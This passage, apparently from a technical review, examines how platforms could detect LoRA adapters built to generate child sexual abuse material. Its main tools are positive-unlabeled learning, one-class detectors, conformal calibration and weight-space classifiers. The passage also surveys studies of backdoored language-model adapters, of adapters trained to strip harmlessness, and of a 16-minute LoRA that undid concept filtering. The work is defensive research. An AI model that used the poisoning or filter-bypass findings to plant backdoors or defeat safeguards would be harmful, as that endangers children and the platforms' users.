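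A platform might instead raise the base rate by looking only at uploads that users have reported. Suppose 1,000 reported adapters include 5 harmful ones. A rule with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90% would flag about one benign file and four or five harmful ones. The sampling error would be about 1, small enough for the signal to be visible. However, reported adapters differ from other adapters in many ways, and a classifier would learn those differences too.

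### When the benign set is not a random sample

The derivation assumes that the labelled benign adapters are a random sample of all benign uploads. A real benign set is more likely to consist of files that were easy to clear, such as landscapes, cartoon characters and adapters whose makers volunteered their training pictures. Call the density of this curated set p₀′. The classifier then estimates

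pᵤ / p₀′ = (p₀ / p₀′) × [(1 − q) + q · p₁ / p₀]

The platform wants the factor in brackets, which stays close to 1 for almost every adapter. The factor in front reflects only the curation and can be any size.

Suppose that adult content makes up 30% of benign uploads but only 5% of the benign set, because reviewers were cautious. The curation factor for an adult adapter is then 6. For the bracketed factor to reach 6, an adapter's features would have to be about 50,000 times as common among harmful adapters as among benign ones. The classifier would therefore rank about 30,000 legal adult adapters near the top of its list, with any harmful adapters that resemble them mixed in. This ranking would be technically correct, since adult content is more common in the uploads than in the benign set. Even a mild mismatch, with 27% adult content in the benign set instead of 30%, produces a factor of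 1.11, which is as large as the signal from features 1,000 times as common among harmful adapters as among benign ones.

A classifier can learn to detect training settings instead of adult content. Suriyakumar and colleagues compared the settings used for SDXL adapters on Civitai. The median rank was 64 for adult adapters and 32 for safe-for-work ones, and the median learning rate was twice as high for adult adapters. A classifier with only safe-for-work adapters in its benign set could therefore do well in training by flagging high ranks. Tags are a poor guide for balancing the set because, as Suriyakumar and colleagues note, uploaders often label adult adapters as safe. Africa and colleagues found a similar problem with methods that flag anything unusual. These methods flagged adapters trained on textures but missed those trained on the held-out age group that mattered.

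Harmful files in the benign set cause a different problem. If the set contains one unnoticed harmful adapter in 10,000, it has the same base rate as the uploads. Both sets then have the same density, so the ratio is 1 everywhere and the classifier has nothing to learn. A random sample of 10,000 uploads therefore can't be used as the benign set without review. On average it would contain one harmful adapter, which reviewers would have to find and remove. Suriyakumar and colleagues faced this uncertainty when their classifier flagged some adult adapters as CSAM adapters. They could not tell whether the classifier was wrong or the adapters' makers had used some CSAM.

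A platform can reduce the bias by comparing only similar adapters, for example adult FLUX adapters of rank 16 with each other. This corrects only for differences that somebody has thought of and recorded. It also splits the data into smaller groups, which increases the sampling error.

### When an authorised body trains the classifier

If an authorised body does the training, it can use ordinary positive-unlabeled learning, with the harmful adapters it holds as labelled positives and the platform's uploads as the unlabeled mixture. Suriyakumar and colleagues worked in a similar way with 18 CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX, all of which stayed with authorised bodies.

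The classifier now estimates p₁/pᵤ instead of pᵤ/p₀, which gives a much larger gap between harmful and ordinary adapters. For features 1,000 times as common among harmful adapters as among benign ones, p₁/pᵤ is about 909, compared with about 1 for an ordinary adapter. In the mirror problem, pᵤ/p₀ was 1.1 for the same features and 1 for an ordinary adapter.

Keeping some harmful adapters aside for testing also makes it possible to measure recall. For a rule with 90% recall, the sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points with 74 such adapters and about 7 with 18. Inferring the recall of the 1% rule from its excess flags would give an error of more than 1,000 percentage points, even if the platform knew the base rate.

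The authorised body may not need a curated benign set. It can treat all the uploads as benign, since only 10 in 100,000 are harmful, and they are representative of what people upload. Kiryo and colleagues give a condition under which unlabeled data are likely to be more useful than labelled negatives, assuming a suitable loss and a classifier that is not too flexible. With 74 harmful adapters, the example platform easily meets this condition when its 100,000 uploads are compared with 10,000 labelled benign adapters. Like the result on guessing q, this concerns the overall error rate, not recall.

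A wrong guess at the base rate matters more here because the labelled class is now the rare one. Du Plessis and colleagues show that training fails if the guess is less than half the true value. A guess ten times too high makes the classifier behave as if harmful adapters were 19 times as common as they are. This mainly shifts the threshold, so a platform can avoid most of the problem by using the classifier only to rank adapters and setting the threshold by how many flags it can review.

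The hardest assumption to defend is "selected completely at random". Authorised bodies get harmful adapters from arrests, user reports and known offender forums, so they probably see more of the blatant ones than of those that pass for ordinary portrait adapters. A classifier trained on their collections could have excellent recall on those collections and still miss many of the harmful adapters that reach the platform.

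Recent work tries to relax the assumption. Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, address rare positives and biased labelling together. They say the usual risk formulas typically can't handle strong imbalance, because the unlabeled data dominate the total. Their method adds a focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right than to those it gets wrong. In tests on 14 public datasets and on detecting misstatements in company accounts, it performed at least as well as the best existing methods on imbalanced data. The method still needs labelled positives, so only the authorised body could use it.

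*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) notes that existing methods for biased labels either estimate each positive's chance of being labelled or make restrictive assumptions about how labelling works. For adapters, the first approach would require estimating how likely investigators are to come across a file with given features, but nobody has data on the files investigators never came across.

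Mansouri and Ben-David show how such bias affects the number of examples needed when a perfect classifier exists. If investigators find one type of harmful adapter at a sixth of its true frequency, the authorised body may need about six times as many examples for the same guarantee. If investigators never find that type, no number of examples is enough.

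## One-class methods: modelling benign adapters alone

One-class methods learn what benign adapters look like from benign examples alone, then flag any adapter that looks different. Because they don't train on uploads, the rarity of harmful uploads does not make training harder. Comparing uploads with benign examples, by contrast, works poorly when only 10 uploads in 100,000 are harmful. However, one-class methods only work if harmful adapters look unusual.

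### Drawing a boundary around benign adapters

The best-known example is the one-class support vector machine, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues described in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001). Each adapter is again a list of numbers x, such as the size of the weight change in each layer. A function Φ maps each list to a point in a space with many more dimensions. In that space, the method looks for a flat boundary that has the benign examples on one side and the origin on the other. For n benign examples, it solves

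minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i

The vector w sets the boundary's direction and ρ sets its offset. The boundary lies at a distance of ρ/‖w‖ from the origin, so the first two terms move it outwards until it is close to the benign examples. If an example is on the wrong side, its ξᵢ is positive, and the last term adds a penalty. The detector flags a new adapter when w·Φ(x) is less than ρ.

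The builder chooses ν (nu), a number between 0 and 1 that sets the maximum share of benign training examples that can fall outside the boundary. With 400 benign adapters and ν = 0.01, at most four can fall outside. A larger ν gives a tighter boundary, which flags more benign adapters and possibly more harmful ones.

The solution depends only on a similarity function, or kernel, so there is no need to compute Φ. The kernel is often close to 1 for two nearly identical adapters and close to 0 for two very different ones. A new adapter's score is a weighted sum of its similarities to certain benign examples near the edge of the set. The boundary can therefore curve around the benign examples in the original feature space, or enclose several separate clusters of them.

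Other one-class methods use simpler scores. A distance score measures how far an adapter is from its nearest benign neighbours. A reconstruction score is the error a model makes when it compresses an adapter to a few numbers and rebuilds it. The model is trained on benign adapters, so a large error means that the adapter lacks the patterns they share. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and counts the splits needed to separate an adapter from the rest, because unusual adapters need fewer.

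All of these methods estimate a region that contains most benign adapters. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many regions contain 95% of the same distribution. Each method selects one using its own geometric rule, and none of these rules depends on whether an adapter is harmful.

### Controlling the false-positive rate

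One-class methods let a platform control the false-positive rate without any harmful examples. The parameter ν does this only roughly, because it limits errors on the training examples and not on new ones. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes a more reliable technique that works with any one-class score.

The platform splits its benign adapters into a training set and a calibration set. It fits the detector to the training set and then scores the n calibration adapters, which the detector has never seen. If higher scores mean more unusual, the conformal p-value of a new upload is

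p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose the platform flags every upload with a p-value of 1% or less. If a new upload is benign and comes from the same source as the calibration adapters, its score is equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 scores. Its chance of landing in the top 1% and being wrongly flagged is therefore at most 1%. This holds for any scoring method and any distribution of scores.

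An upload that outscores every calibration adapter gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1). With 400 calibration adapters this is 1/401, so the platform cannot certify a false-positive rate below about 0.25%, or about 249 false flags on the example platform. Certifying a rate of 0.01%, or ten false flags, takes about 10,000 calibration adapters on top of those used for training.

Even then, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the platform might have drawn. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual rate for a single set. When the platform flags only uploads that score higher than every adapter in the set, the probability that the actual rate exceeds v is (1 − v)ⁿ. The table uses this formula to give the rate that a platform could be 95% confident of staying below.

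| Calibration adapters | Lowest average false-positive rate | Average false flags on the example platform | Rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.25% | 249 | 0.75% |
| 2,500 | 0.04% | 40 | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.003% | 3 | 0.01% |

The second row is roughly what a platform could achieve for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was the base model for about 2,500 of the adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed. A platform would probably need a separate calibration set for each base model.

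Bates and colleagues also prove that conformal p-values work with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the expected share of flags that are false. To keep that share at or below half on the example platform, the procedure would flag ten uploads only if each had a p-value of 0.005% or less. Such small p-values require about 20,000 calibration adapters.

A correct false-positive rate does not guarantee that the detector catches harmful adapters. If the platform replaced the detector's scores with random numbers, the false-positive rate would still be correct, but recall would be only as high as that rate. An authorised body has to measure recall, because doing so requires running the detector on harmful adapters.

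### When uploads change

The guarantee fails if new benign uploads differ from the calibration adapters, and uploads change constantly as users move to new base models and developers change the default settings of training software. Suppose a platform has calibrated its detector to a false-positive rate of 0.01%. A new training program then becomes popular and accounts for 2% of uploads, and a quarter of the benign adapters it produces score above the threshold. The false-positive rate rises to about 0.5%, so the platform gets about 510 false flags per 100,000 benign uploads instead of 10. The rate will also be higher than expected from the first day if the calibration set consists of adapters that were easy to confirm as benign.

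Recalibrating on recent uploads would fix this, but checking 10,000 of them every few months would take a lot of work. The platform could instead skip the checking. About one in 10,000 uploads would be harmful, which hardly affects the false-positive rate. But if that one adapter had a high score, it would raise the threshold, and the detector would miss others like it. Unchecked uploads are still much more useful for calibrating a one-class detector than as the benign half of a comparison, where the same contamination removes the signal entirely.

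Recalibration also makes it harder to notice a real increase in harmful uploads. If a new kind of harmful adapter becomes common enough, it will be part of the next calibration set, and the detector will treat it as normal.

### Why unusual adapters need not be harmful

A calibrated detector reliably flags the most unusual uploads. Whether these include the harmful ones depends partly on how the builder describes an adapter.

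Many one-class methods treat an adapter as unusual if it lies where benign adapters have a low density. Le Lan and Dinh show that density depends on the scale used to record each feature, so a detector can flag different adapters when the same information is recorded differently. For example, suppose the overall size s of an adapter's weight change is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among benign adapters, so no size looks more unusual than another. If the builder records s² instead, the density becomes 1/(2s), and the largest changes look the most unusual. If the builder records the logarithm of s, the density becomes s, and the smallest changes look the most unusual.

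Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any data and practically any ranking of the examples, there is a reversible way of re-describing the examples that makes their densities follow that ranking. A detector can therefore rank anomalies wrongly even if it uses the exact density of benign examples, and collecting more benign examples will not correct the ranking.

The problem also arises with ordinary descriptions, although the proof uses specially constructed ones and Le Lan and Dinh say that people rarely design features to confuse a detector. For example, s, s² and the logarithm of s are all ordinary choices, and a builder with no harmful examples cannot tell which is best. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that the builder must add some knowledge of what the anomalies look like. Flagging low density already includes an implicit guess, since it is equivalent to assuming that harmful adapters are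 spread evenly over whatever scale the builder has chosen.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) and its longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), study theoretically when a detector trained only on normal examples can recognise data from outside the training distribution. One-class detection is the special case in which all the training data belong to a single class. Under their definition, the problem is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best possible performance as the number of normal examples grows, whatever the anomalies are.

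They prove that the problem is not learnable in general if normal and anomalous examples can overlap. The benign training examples are the same whatever the harmful adapters look like, so they give no basis for choosing between detectors that suit different kinds of harm. For example, if benign adapters fall into 100 equally common types, a platform that tolerates a false-positive rate of 1% can flag only one type. If all the harmful adapters resemble one type, the platform has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it, however many benign adapters it collects.

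Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can be impossible even when normal and anomalous examples don't overlap and the number of normal examples is unlimited. It becomes possible if every anomaly is more than some known distance from every normal example. The detector can then flag anything farther than that from all its training examples. This catches every anomaly, and false positives decline as the training examples fill in the normal region. But filling it in can take an enormous number of examples. Ten features, each divided into ten steps, have ten billion combinations to cover.

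Such a gap probably does not separate harmful adapters from benign ones, and adapters trained on innocent photographs of a child are the clearest problem. Adapters trained on abuse images may also have a lot in common with those trained on legal adult images, and a face adapter may be closer to both of these than to a landscape adapter.

These theorems concern the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri note that detectors of this kind work reasonably well on many benchmarks, and suggest that real data may have helpful properties that the theorems do not assume. Experiments are needed to determine whether adapters have such properties.

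### Evidence from backdoored language-model adapters

Some of the most encouraging results come from language models. In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) looked for adapters with a backdoor, or secret trigger, by examining only the weights, without running the model.

Their method splits a rank-16 weight change BA into 16 separate input–output patterns, each with a strength given by its singular value. The researchers expected a backdoor to appear as one unusually strong pattern, because linking a trigger to a fixed response is a simple task. They measured the strongest pattern's share of the total strength, along with four related statistics, including the overall size of the change.

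For an early version of the study, researchers trained 400 benign adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on eight kinds of public data, such as mathematics problems and general instructions. They also trained 100 poisoned adapters, with the trigger in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. For each statistic, they measured how far an adapter was from the average of the 400 benign ones. The detector correctly classified 49 of 50 benign test adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones. A revised version analysed four of the model's weight matrices separately and separated benign from poisoned adapters perfectly on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

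This sounds like a one-class method, and the early version describes it as flagging adapters that "deviate from normal patterns". But the researchers used poisoned adapters at several stages:

- They used logistic regression on benign and poisoned adapters together to decide how much weight each statistic should get.
- They set the threshold by looking at the scores of both groups.
- They chose to work with layer 21 of the model because poisoned adapters stood out there. On a separability scale from 0 to 1, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07.

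A builder with only benign adapters could not have done any of this. According to the revised version, each new family of models requires a labelled calibration set. The study is good evidence that the weights contain a signal, but it does not show that someone could find it using only benign adapters.

A worked example in the early version gives some idea of how calibrating on benign adapters alone might perform. One poisoned adapter's overall weight change was 2.76 standard deviations above the benign average, the largest deviation among its five statistics. If benign adapters followed a bell curve, about 0.3% of them, or about 290 files on the example platform, would be at least that far above average. Combining the statistics would help, but several overlap heavily.

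The test sets were also small for this purpose. Even a detector that flags none of 50 benign adapters could have an actual false-positive rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence. On the example platform, that rate would produce about 5,800 false flags.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) came closer to a one-class test. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 models to recognise malicious prompts, and poisoned some so that they classified any prompt containing a certain phrase as harmless. Lelle then measured the size of the weight change in each of 196 matrices and calculated how much those sizes varied within an adapter. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this number alone perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones (AUROC 1).

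Lelle set the threshold at the highest value among the clean adapters, without using the poisoned ones. However, a threshold calibrated on four adapters cannot guarantee a false-positive rate below one in five. Lelle also compared how well 19 statistics separated the two groups, and someone building a detector without poisoned adapters would not have known which one to use. Measures of singular-value concentration, the signal that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues relied on, had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. The results may differ because Lelle's adapters changed matrices throughout the model, while the other study focused on one layer.

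The best statistic also changed from one model to another. On the Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the AUROC of Lelle's leading statistic fell to about 0.65, because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poisoning did. On a small Llama model, that statistic's AUROC was 0.56, but the average size of the weight changes separated the groups perfectly. The perfect separation comes from three clean and three poisoned adapters. A useless statistic would separate groups that small one time in ten, in one direction or the other, so with 19 candidates some perfect scores are likely by chance.

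Ordinary variation in how people train adapters could easily hide differences this small. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, the lowest poisoned value was about 1% above the highest clean one. Raising the rank from 16 to 32 increased the clean values by about a fifth. When Lelle applied the rank-16 threshold to other ranks, it caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A platform can read an adapter's rank and set a separate threshold for each rank, but it often can't tell how long the maker trained the adapter or at what learning rate.

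### Why a prohibited subject may leave no structural mark

A backdoor could plausibly change the structure of an adapter's weights because the adapter has to perform its advertised task and also respond to the trigger, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found signs of this extra function in the Llama adapters, whose trigger made the model print a word beginning with "HACK". As they increased the share of poisoned training examples from 1% to 5%, the strongest pattern in one of the matrices became more closely aligned with that word.

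An adapter that produces CSAM needs no such extra function. Its maker can use the same software, rank and number of images as someone teaching a model to draw a cartoon character. The two adapters differ in what they depict, and statistics based on singular values leave out most of that information. A weight change can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions. Two adapters with the same Σ have the same overall size and concentration, even if differences in U and V make one draw castles and the other draw abuse.

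Harmful adapters might still be structurally unusual for other reasons. Offenders may share training recipes that use distinctive settings, or a base model may need an unusually large change to depict something its developers removed from the training data. A detector could use either difference, but it would also flag benign adapters with similar settings or equally unfamiliar subjects.

Backdoor detection would be more directly useful against an adapter maker who hides prohibited content behind a secret word. But image adapters normally link a rare word to a fixed result, a pattern that is suspicious in a language-model adapter.

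A detector therefore probably has to use the directions in U and V to recognise a prohibited subject. But every new character, face or art style can also produce new directions, so a one-class detector has no basis for singling out the harmful one. That may be why novelty detection missed the held-out age group in the experiments by Africa and colleagues.

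## Controlled experiments: training on legal stand-ins and reading the weights

A builder who cannot hold harmful adapters can train a detector on legal adapters that resemble them. For example, the builder can train a few hundred adapters, some on harmless pictures of children and others on harmless pictures of adults, fit an ordinary classifier to tell the two kinds apart, and run it on uploads. The harmless pictures of children are a stand-in, meaning legal material that shares something with the prohibited material.

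Training on legal stand-ins avoids two problems with learning from benign and unlabeled adapters. The builder can make as many examples of each class as needed, so the rarity of harmful uploads doesn't limit training. The labels also show which differences between adapters matter, which a one-class method cannot learn. However, the builder must assume that a detector trained on the stand-in also responds to the real target, and only an authorised body can check this.

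### Earlier work on reading adapter weights

The approach requires identifying what an adapter depicts without generating images. Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024) showed in *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* that an adapter's weights reveal artistic style. They trained 30 adapters for each of 140 painters, each on a different random selection of 15 paintings. They reduced each adapter's weights to 149 numbers and used a standard algorithm to sort the adapters into 140 groups without any information about the painters. On adapters held back for testing, the groups matched the painters with a score of 96.5%, where 0% is chance. Sorting by features of the paintings scored 89.0% at best.

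All of those adapters had rank 16 and the same training settings, which is not true of uploads. Africa and colleagues later ran the same procedure on rank-16 adapters with varied settings and a range of subjects, and its AUROC was only 0.673.

Duszenko and Bielak (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, releasing 100,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The adapters covered 264 classes of object in ten broad categories, such as dogs, cars and fruit. They trained a neural network to predict the broad category from the weights alone. Its best accuracy was 42% with 1,000 adapters, 81% with 10,000 and 93% with 50,000, compared with 10% for guessing. These adapters were also uniform, all with rank 1 and trained for 200 steps at the same learning rate.

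Duszenko and Bielak also tried to detect adult content. They trained 80 adapters on sexually explicit anime and manga images and 80 on neutral subjects, and a classifier using the raw weights of one layer was right 98% of the time. But the neutral images came from ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, so a classifier that only distinguished drawings from photographs could have scored just as well. The test set also had only 32 adapters, and the researchers chose the layer that performed best in evaluation, which tends to inflate the result.

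Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, help explain why a detector must be specific to one base model. They trained 500 small image classifiers from a shared starting point and another 500 from separate random ones. A simple method that read the weights was 84% accurate at identifying which classes a model had learned in the first group, and 50% accurate, or no better than chance, in the second. Adding models from other families to the method's training data worsened its results on the original family.

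Horwitz and colleagues also matched fine-tuned Stable Diffusion models to written descriptions of their training data, with 89.8% accuracy. In principle, a platform could use this method to search for a prohibited category by describing it in words. But the method has to learn how words relate to weights from models whose training data is known. If that data is all harmless, the method has to extrapolate to descriptions of abuse, much as a detector trained on legal stand-ins has to extrapolate to illegal material.

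An adapter's weights can reveal its training objective as well as the subject it was trained on. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that a classifier perfectly separated every pair of training objectives among 38 language-model adapters. For adapters trained to undo a model's harmlessness, a score computed from the weights also correlated with compliance with harmful requests, at 0.72. The correlation was specific to that objective, so knowing an adapter's training objective doesn't always reveal how it will behave.

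### The leading singular direction

Africa and colleagues use a smaller part of the weights, which they chose on theoretical grounds. Their method starts from the singular value decomposition, the same split of the weight change that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used to look for backdoors:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece adds u to the output to the extent that the input resembles v. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest by σ. The method keeps only u₁, the output direction of the strongest piece, called the leading left singular vector.

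The columns of B also describe what the adapter adds to the output, but they can differ completely between two adapters that behave identically, as file hashes can. The vector u₁ depends only on the product and is unique apart from its sign, as long as one piece is stronger than all the others.

The case for u₁ rests on an idealised adapter that has learned a single subject. Such an adapter needs a cue a, which determines when the subject is relevant, and a direction w, which pushes the image towards the subject. Its weight change is

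ΔW = γwaᵀ

where γ is the strength. This matrix has rank one, so its only left singular direction is w. A different trigger word would change a, and rescaling the adapter would change γ, but neither would change w.

Training can produce roughly this form. At each step, gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of gxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and g shows how the layer's output should change to reduce the error. If all the training images show the same subject, the g vectors should have a component w in common. Over many steps, the contributions along w add up to a rank-one matrix, and everything else goes into a remainder E. If S is the size of the rank-one part and ‖E‖ is smaller than S, then

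sin(angle between u₁ and w) ≤ ‖E‖ / (S − ‖E‖)

If the remainder is a fifth the size of the shared part, u₁ is within about 14 degrees of w. If the remainder is at least half the size of the shared part, the formula no longer limits the angle.

LoRA's usual initialisation is another reason to prefer u₁ to v₁, the input direction. Training normally starts with B at zero and A filled with random numbers. The first step therefore passes the cue through the random matrix A, which distorts it, but leaves the output direction w intact. In the experiments, classifiers using u₁ had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.822 for those using v₁. Combining the two was no better than using u₁ alone.

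### The 957 harmless adapters

The main test used 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, none of them trained on harmful material. 300 were trained on faces of different apparent ages, 300 on groups of related species, 100 each on birds, scenes and everyday objects, 47 on textures, and 10 on types of land seen from above. Africa and colleagues varied the rank, learning rate and optimizer at random, so that a classifier could not succeed by recognising a category's usual settings.

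For each adapter, the researchers computed u₁ in 16 cross-attention layers and joined the results into a list of 12,480 numbers. They trained simple classifiers on four fifths of the adapters and tested them on the rest, rotating until every adapter had been tested. Computing the features takes only linear algebra on an ordinary processor, with no prompts or generated images.

The faces were AI-generated and divided into child, youth and adult. *AI-Face* (Lin, Santosh and colleagues, 2024), the source of the faces, defines a child as 0 to 14, a youth as 15 to 24 and an adult as 25 to 44. A model estimated the ages of the generated faces. The legal boundary at 18 falls inside the youth group, so even a perfect score on these three classes would not show that a detector can tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

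### Accuracy with labelled stand-ins

The classifier separated the three age groups with an average AUROC of 0.993 over three comparisons, each between one group and the other two. All the faces came from one collection, so differences between image sources can't explain the result. Detectors for newer base models did nearly as well, with 0.987 on SDXL and 0.978 on FLUX, the most common base model in the researchers' survey of uploads.

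The AUROC averaged 0.976 across all seven categories. It fell to 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the labels, as expected if the classifier had been using a real signal. Classifiers trained to predict an adapter's rank, learning rate or optimizer from u₁ also did no better than chance, so the detector was not relying on these training settings.

Three adapters per category were enough for an AUROC of about 0.87, and 80 raised it to about 0.97. A child-safety team could train that many for a new stand-in at modest cost.

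Choosing one of the seven categories was harder than ranking. The classifier chose correctly 76% of the time, averaged over the categories. It mostly confused visually similar categories, such as birds and scenes.

Classifiers given only the singular values, without the directions, still had an AUROC of 0.959 on the seven categories. This doesn't fit the theory well, since the AUROC would be close to 0.5 if the singular values revealed nothing about the subject. A possible explanation is that each category came from its own image collection, and some collections are much more varied than others, which could affect the singular values. The researchers did not report the same comparison for the age groups alone, where this explanation would not apply.

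### The same features without labels

Africa and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether benign adapters alone are enough. They left out one category at a time, modelled the others without labels, and measured whether the left-out adapters looked unusual. They used two measures, the distance from an adapter to its nearest neighbours and the error when a compressed model of the other categories reconstructed it.

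| Category | AUROC with labels | AUROC as a novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.951 | 0.96 |
| Scenes | 0.963 | 0.92 |
| Faces | 0.998 | 0.49 |

Faces were one of the easiest categories to separate from the rest when labels were available. A detector without labels, which measured only distance from the benign examples, was no more likely to score face adapters as unusual than adapters from the categories it was trained on, even though u₁ contained the information needed to distinguish them.

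The face adapters were probably no farther out than the others, which fits the earlier point that every new subject can produce new directions. A texture adapter, however, has no object or scene in it and is an outlier.

The experiment covered only two simple novelty scores and a handful of categories, so another one-class method might do better. But novelty detection failed here even though the features were known to contain the necessary information. A platform would have no warning of such a failure, because its results on textures and scenes would look excellent.

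### Performance on unfamiliar adapters

Most uploaded adapters have nothing to do with facial age, so a useful detector should not confidently assign them to an age group. The researchers applied the age classifier to 627 adapters for birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. It never gave any age group a probability above 70%. Its top probability averaged 37%, barely above the 33% that equal probabilities for the three groups would give. Estimating how many false flags a platform should expect from a detector with no errors in 627 trials requires a separate calculation.

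The same low confidence could make the detector miss harmful adapters. Its confidence was just as low on 100 adapters trained on people without age labels, with an average top probability of 40%. The study does not give these people's ages. Low confidence is appropriate if each adapter was trained on people of many ages. But if most of the adapters were trained on adults, the detector should have classified them as adult, and its low confidence would suggest that it can identify age only for the kind of face picture used in its training.

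Birds appeared in two of the image collections, so the researchers trained a bird detector on one and tested it on the other, then swapped the two. The AUROC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when the training data included both collections. Africa and colleagues conclude that u₁ records the subject and not merely the image source, since 0.77 and 0.85 are both well above chance. But the drop from 0.957 shows that the source matters too. At an AUROC of 0.77, a typical harmful adapter on the example platform would rank below about 23,000 benign ones.

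The bird test may exaggerate the effect, because one of the two collections contained only one genus of woodpeckers and the other contained many kinds of bird. Nobody ran the equivalent test for age, with faces from a second collection. That result would be more informative for a platform, because its uploads come from thousands of sources that no builder has seen.

### From harmless faces to a prohibited combination

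The researchers trained 270 adapters on mixtures of child and adult faces, from 10% to 90% child, to test whether the detector could recognise partial matches. The detector had been trained only on unmixed adapters. Its estimated probability of "child" rose steadily with the share of child images, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean the two always rose together). The estimate passed 0.5 at about 55% child images.

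Africa and colleagues present this as evidence that a detector trained on a stand-in can extend towards the real target. It is good evidence for mixtures of the two things the detector was trained on, but CSAM adds a second concept, sexual content, which appeared in none of the training adapters. No experiment in the study, including the mixture experiment, shows what happens to the child signal when an adapter learns both concepts at once.

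The rank-one argument suggests what might happen. Suppose learning about children pushes a layer's output in one direction and learning sexual content pushes it in a perpendicular direction. If the adapter learns both as one instruction, u₁ lies between the two. With equal strengths, u₁ is 45 degrees from the child direction, and the age detector might still respond. If the sexual content is three times as strong, the angle is 72 degrees and little of the child signal remains. If the adapter learns them as two separate instructions, u₁ contains only the stronger one. The combination could also produce a new direction that resembles neither, and then the stand-in would not help.

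Even an age detector that worked perfectly would flag harmless adapters of children, such as family portraits and picture-book characters. If these made up 1% of the benign files on the example platform, there would be about 1,000 of them, compared with 10 harmful adapters. A platform would therefore want a second detector, trained on legal adult content, and would look for adapters that score high on both. Separate scores would also suit a platform that tolerates moderate adult content but nothing sexual that involves minors, a policy Suriyakumar and colleagues give as an example.

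Researchers could test this design on a legal combination by training one detector for children and another for glasses, then running both on adapters trained on images of children wearing glasses. None of these studies did this, though two research groups have used glasses to study how image models combine concepts.

### How a combination can arise from its parts

Kale and colleagues trained image generators from scratch on 4,000 photographs of people with a certain hair colour and no glasses, plus a varying number of photographs of people with glasses and a different hair colour. No training photograph showed the first hair colour together with glasses. When that colour was blonde and the training set included 750 photographs of people with glasses, about 0.1% of the generated images showed blonde people with glasses. With 1,000 such photographs, the share was 1.5%.

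Steering the model made the combination much more common. In a version of the experiment with black hair, the researchers directed the first part of the denoising towards one feature and the rest towards the other. The model combined them 9% of the time after seeing only 64 pictures of glasses and 27% of the time after 250.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used a stand-in closer to real CSAM, "child wearing glasses". Glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child. The team trained models with the Stable Diffusion 1 design after removing most pictures of children from the training data. The best automatic filter found 94% of the pictures of children in one of their two image collections. An attacker still needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance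 of generating an image of a child wearing glasses, although the children looked several years older than those from an unfiltered model.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models with a rank-16 LoRA on 1,000 pictures of children, which took 16 minutes. This almost entirely undid the filtering. One model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no extra attempts. The researchers had not chosen the pictures for glasses, but the base model could already generate glasses, and the adapter added the ability to generate children.

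The same thing happened with a concept that the base model had not been trained on. Creţu and colleagues trained a LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, a Pokémon that first appeared after the model's release. When they prompted the adapted model for Sprigatito wearing glasses, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito with glasses.

These results are partly encouraging for detection. If models build combinations out of parts, an adapter trained on a combination might carry traces of each part, which detectors for those parts might find. But the experiments measured generated images, and nobody examined whether the weight changes add up in the same way.

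They also show that the adapter itself need not contain the prohibited combination. If the base model can already depict nudity, an adapter trained only on innocent pictures of a child can be used to produce abuse images.

### Doubts about the stand-ins

Creţu and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their stand-in. They chose glasses on the hypothesis that CSAM, like glasses, is a modification of how a child appears, which they can't legally test. They say that CSAM is more complex and that a model's abilities may differ for the two. All their pictures contain faces, and any visible bodies are clothed. Real abuse images may depend on body poses, and offenders may leave out the face so that no one can identify the child.

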